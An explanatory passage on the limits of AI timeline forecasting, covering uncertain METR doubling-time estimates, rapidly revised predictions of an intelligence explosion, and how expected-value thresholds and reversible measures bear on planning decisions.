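Scenarios usually come without probabilities, so a planner cannot work out from them how much to spend on each possibility. A detailed scenario can also seem more likely than it is. Kahn and Wiener warned that their "surprise-free" projection might have less than a one per cent chance of coming true and still be more likely than any other single future.

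### False precision and decisions that need a date

Forecasts often look more exact than the data behind them. METR's doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with its old set of tasks and 89 with the new one, which is the difference between 10-fold and 17-fold growth a year. METR's estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 had an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Someone who sees only the central estimates and a straight line may put far too much trust in the date where the line crosses a threshold.

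Published forecast dates can also change quickly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how, within weeks of METR's report on Anthropic, leading forecasters were warning that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could come as early as 2027. It is reasonable to revise a forecast after new evidence, but critics could not check most of this evidence, and a planner who had relied on the previous dates would have had to start again.

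Some decisions need only a rough probability. Suppose a precaution costs 10 million dollars and would prevent a loss of 200 million if AGI arrived within ten years. It is worth buying if the chance of AGI in that time is above 5 per cent, so a forecaster who says 15 per cent and one who says 60 per cent should both buy it. If the precaution costs 80 million, the threshold rises to 40 per cent and only the second forecaster should buy it, so the forecast is too uncertain to settle the decision.

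Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it fails when superintelligence arrives in 2027 or has no fallback if progress takes longer. Governments and companies can follow this advice by choosing measures they can speed up or reverse. The advice helps less with commitments that bring benefits only after a fixed number of years. A half-built nuclear power station can't supply future data centres, and a student deciding whether to begin eight years of medical training has to act as though one timeline were right.
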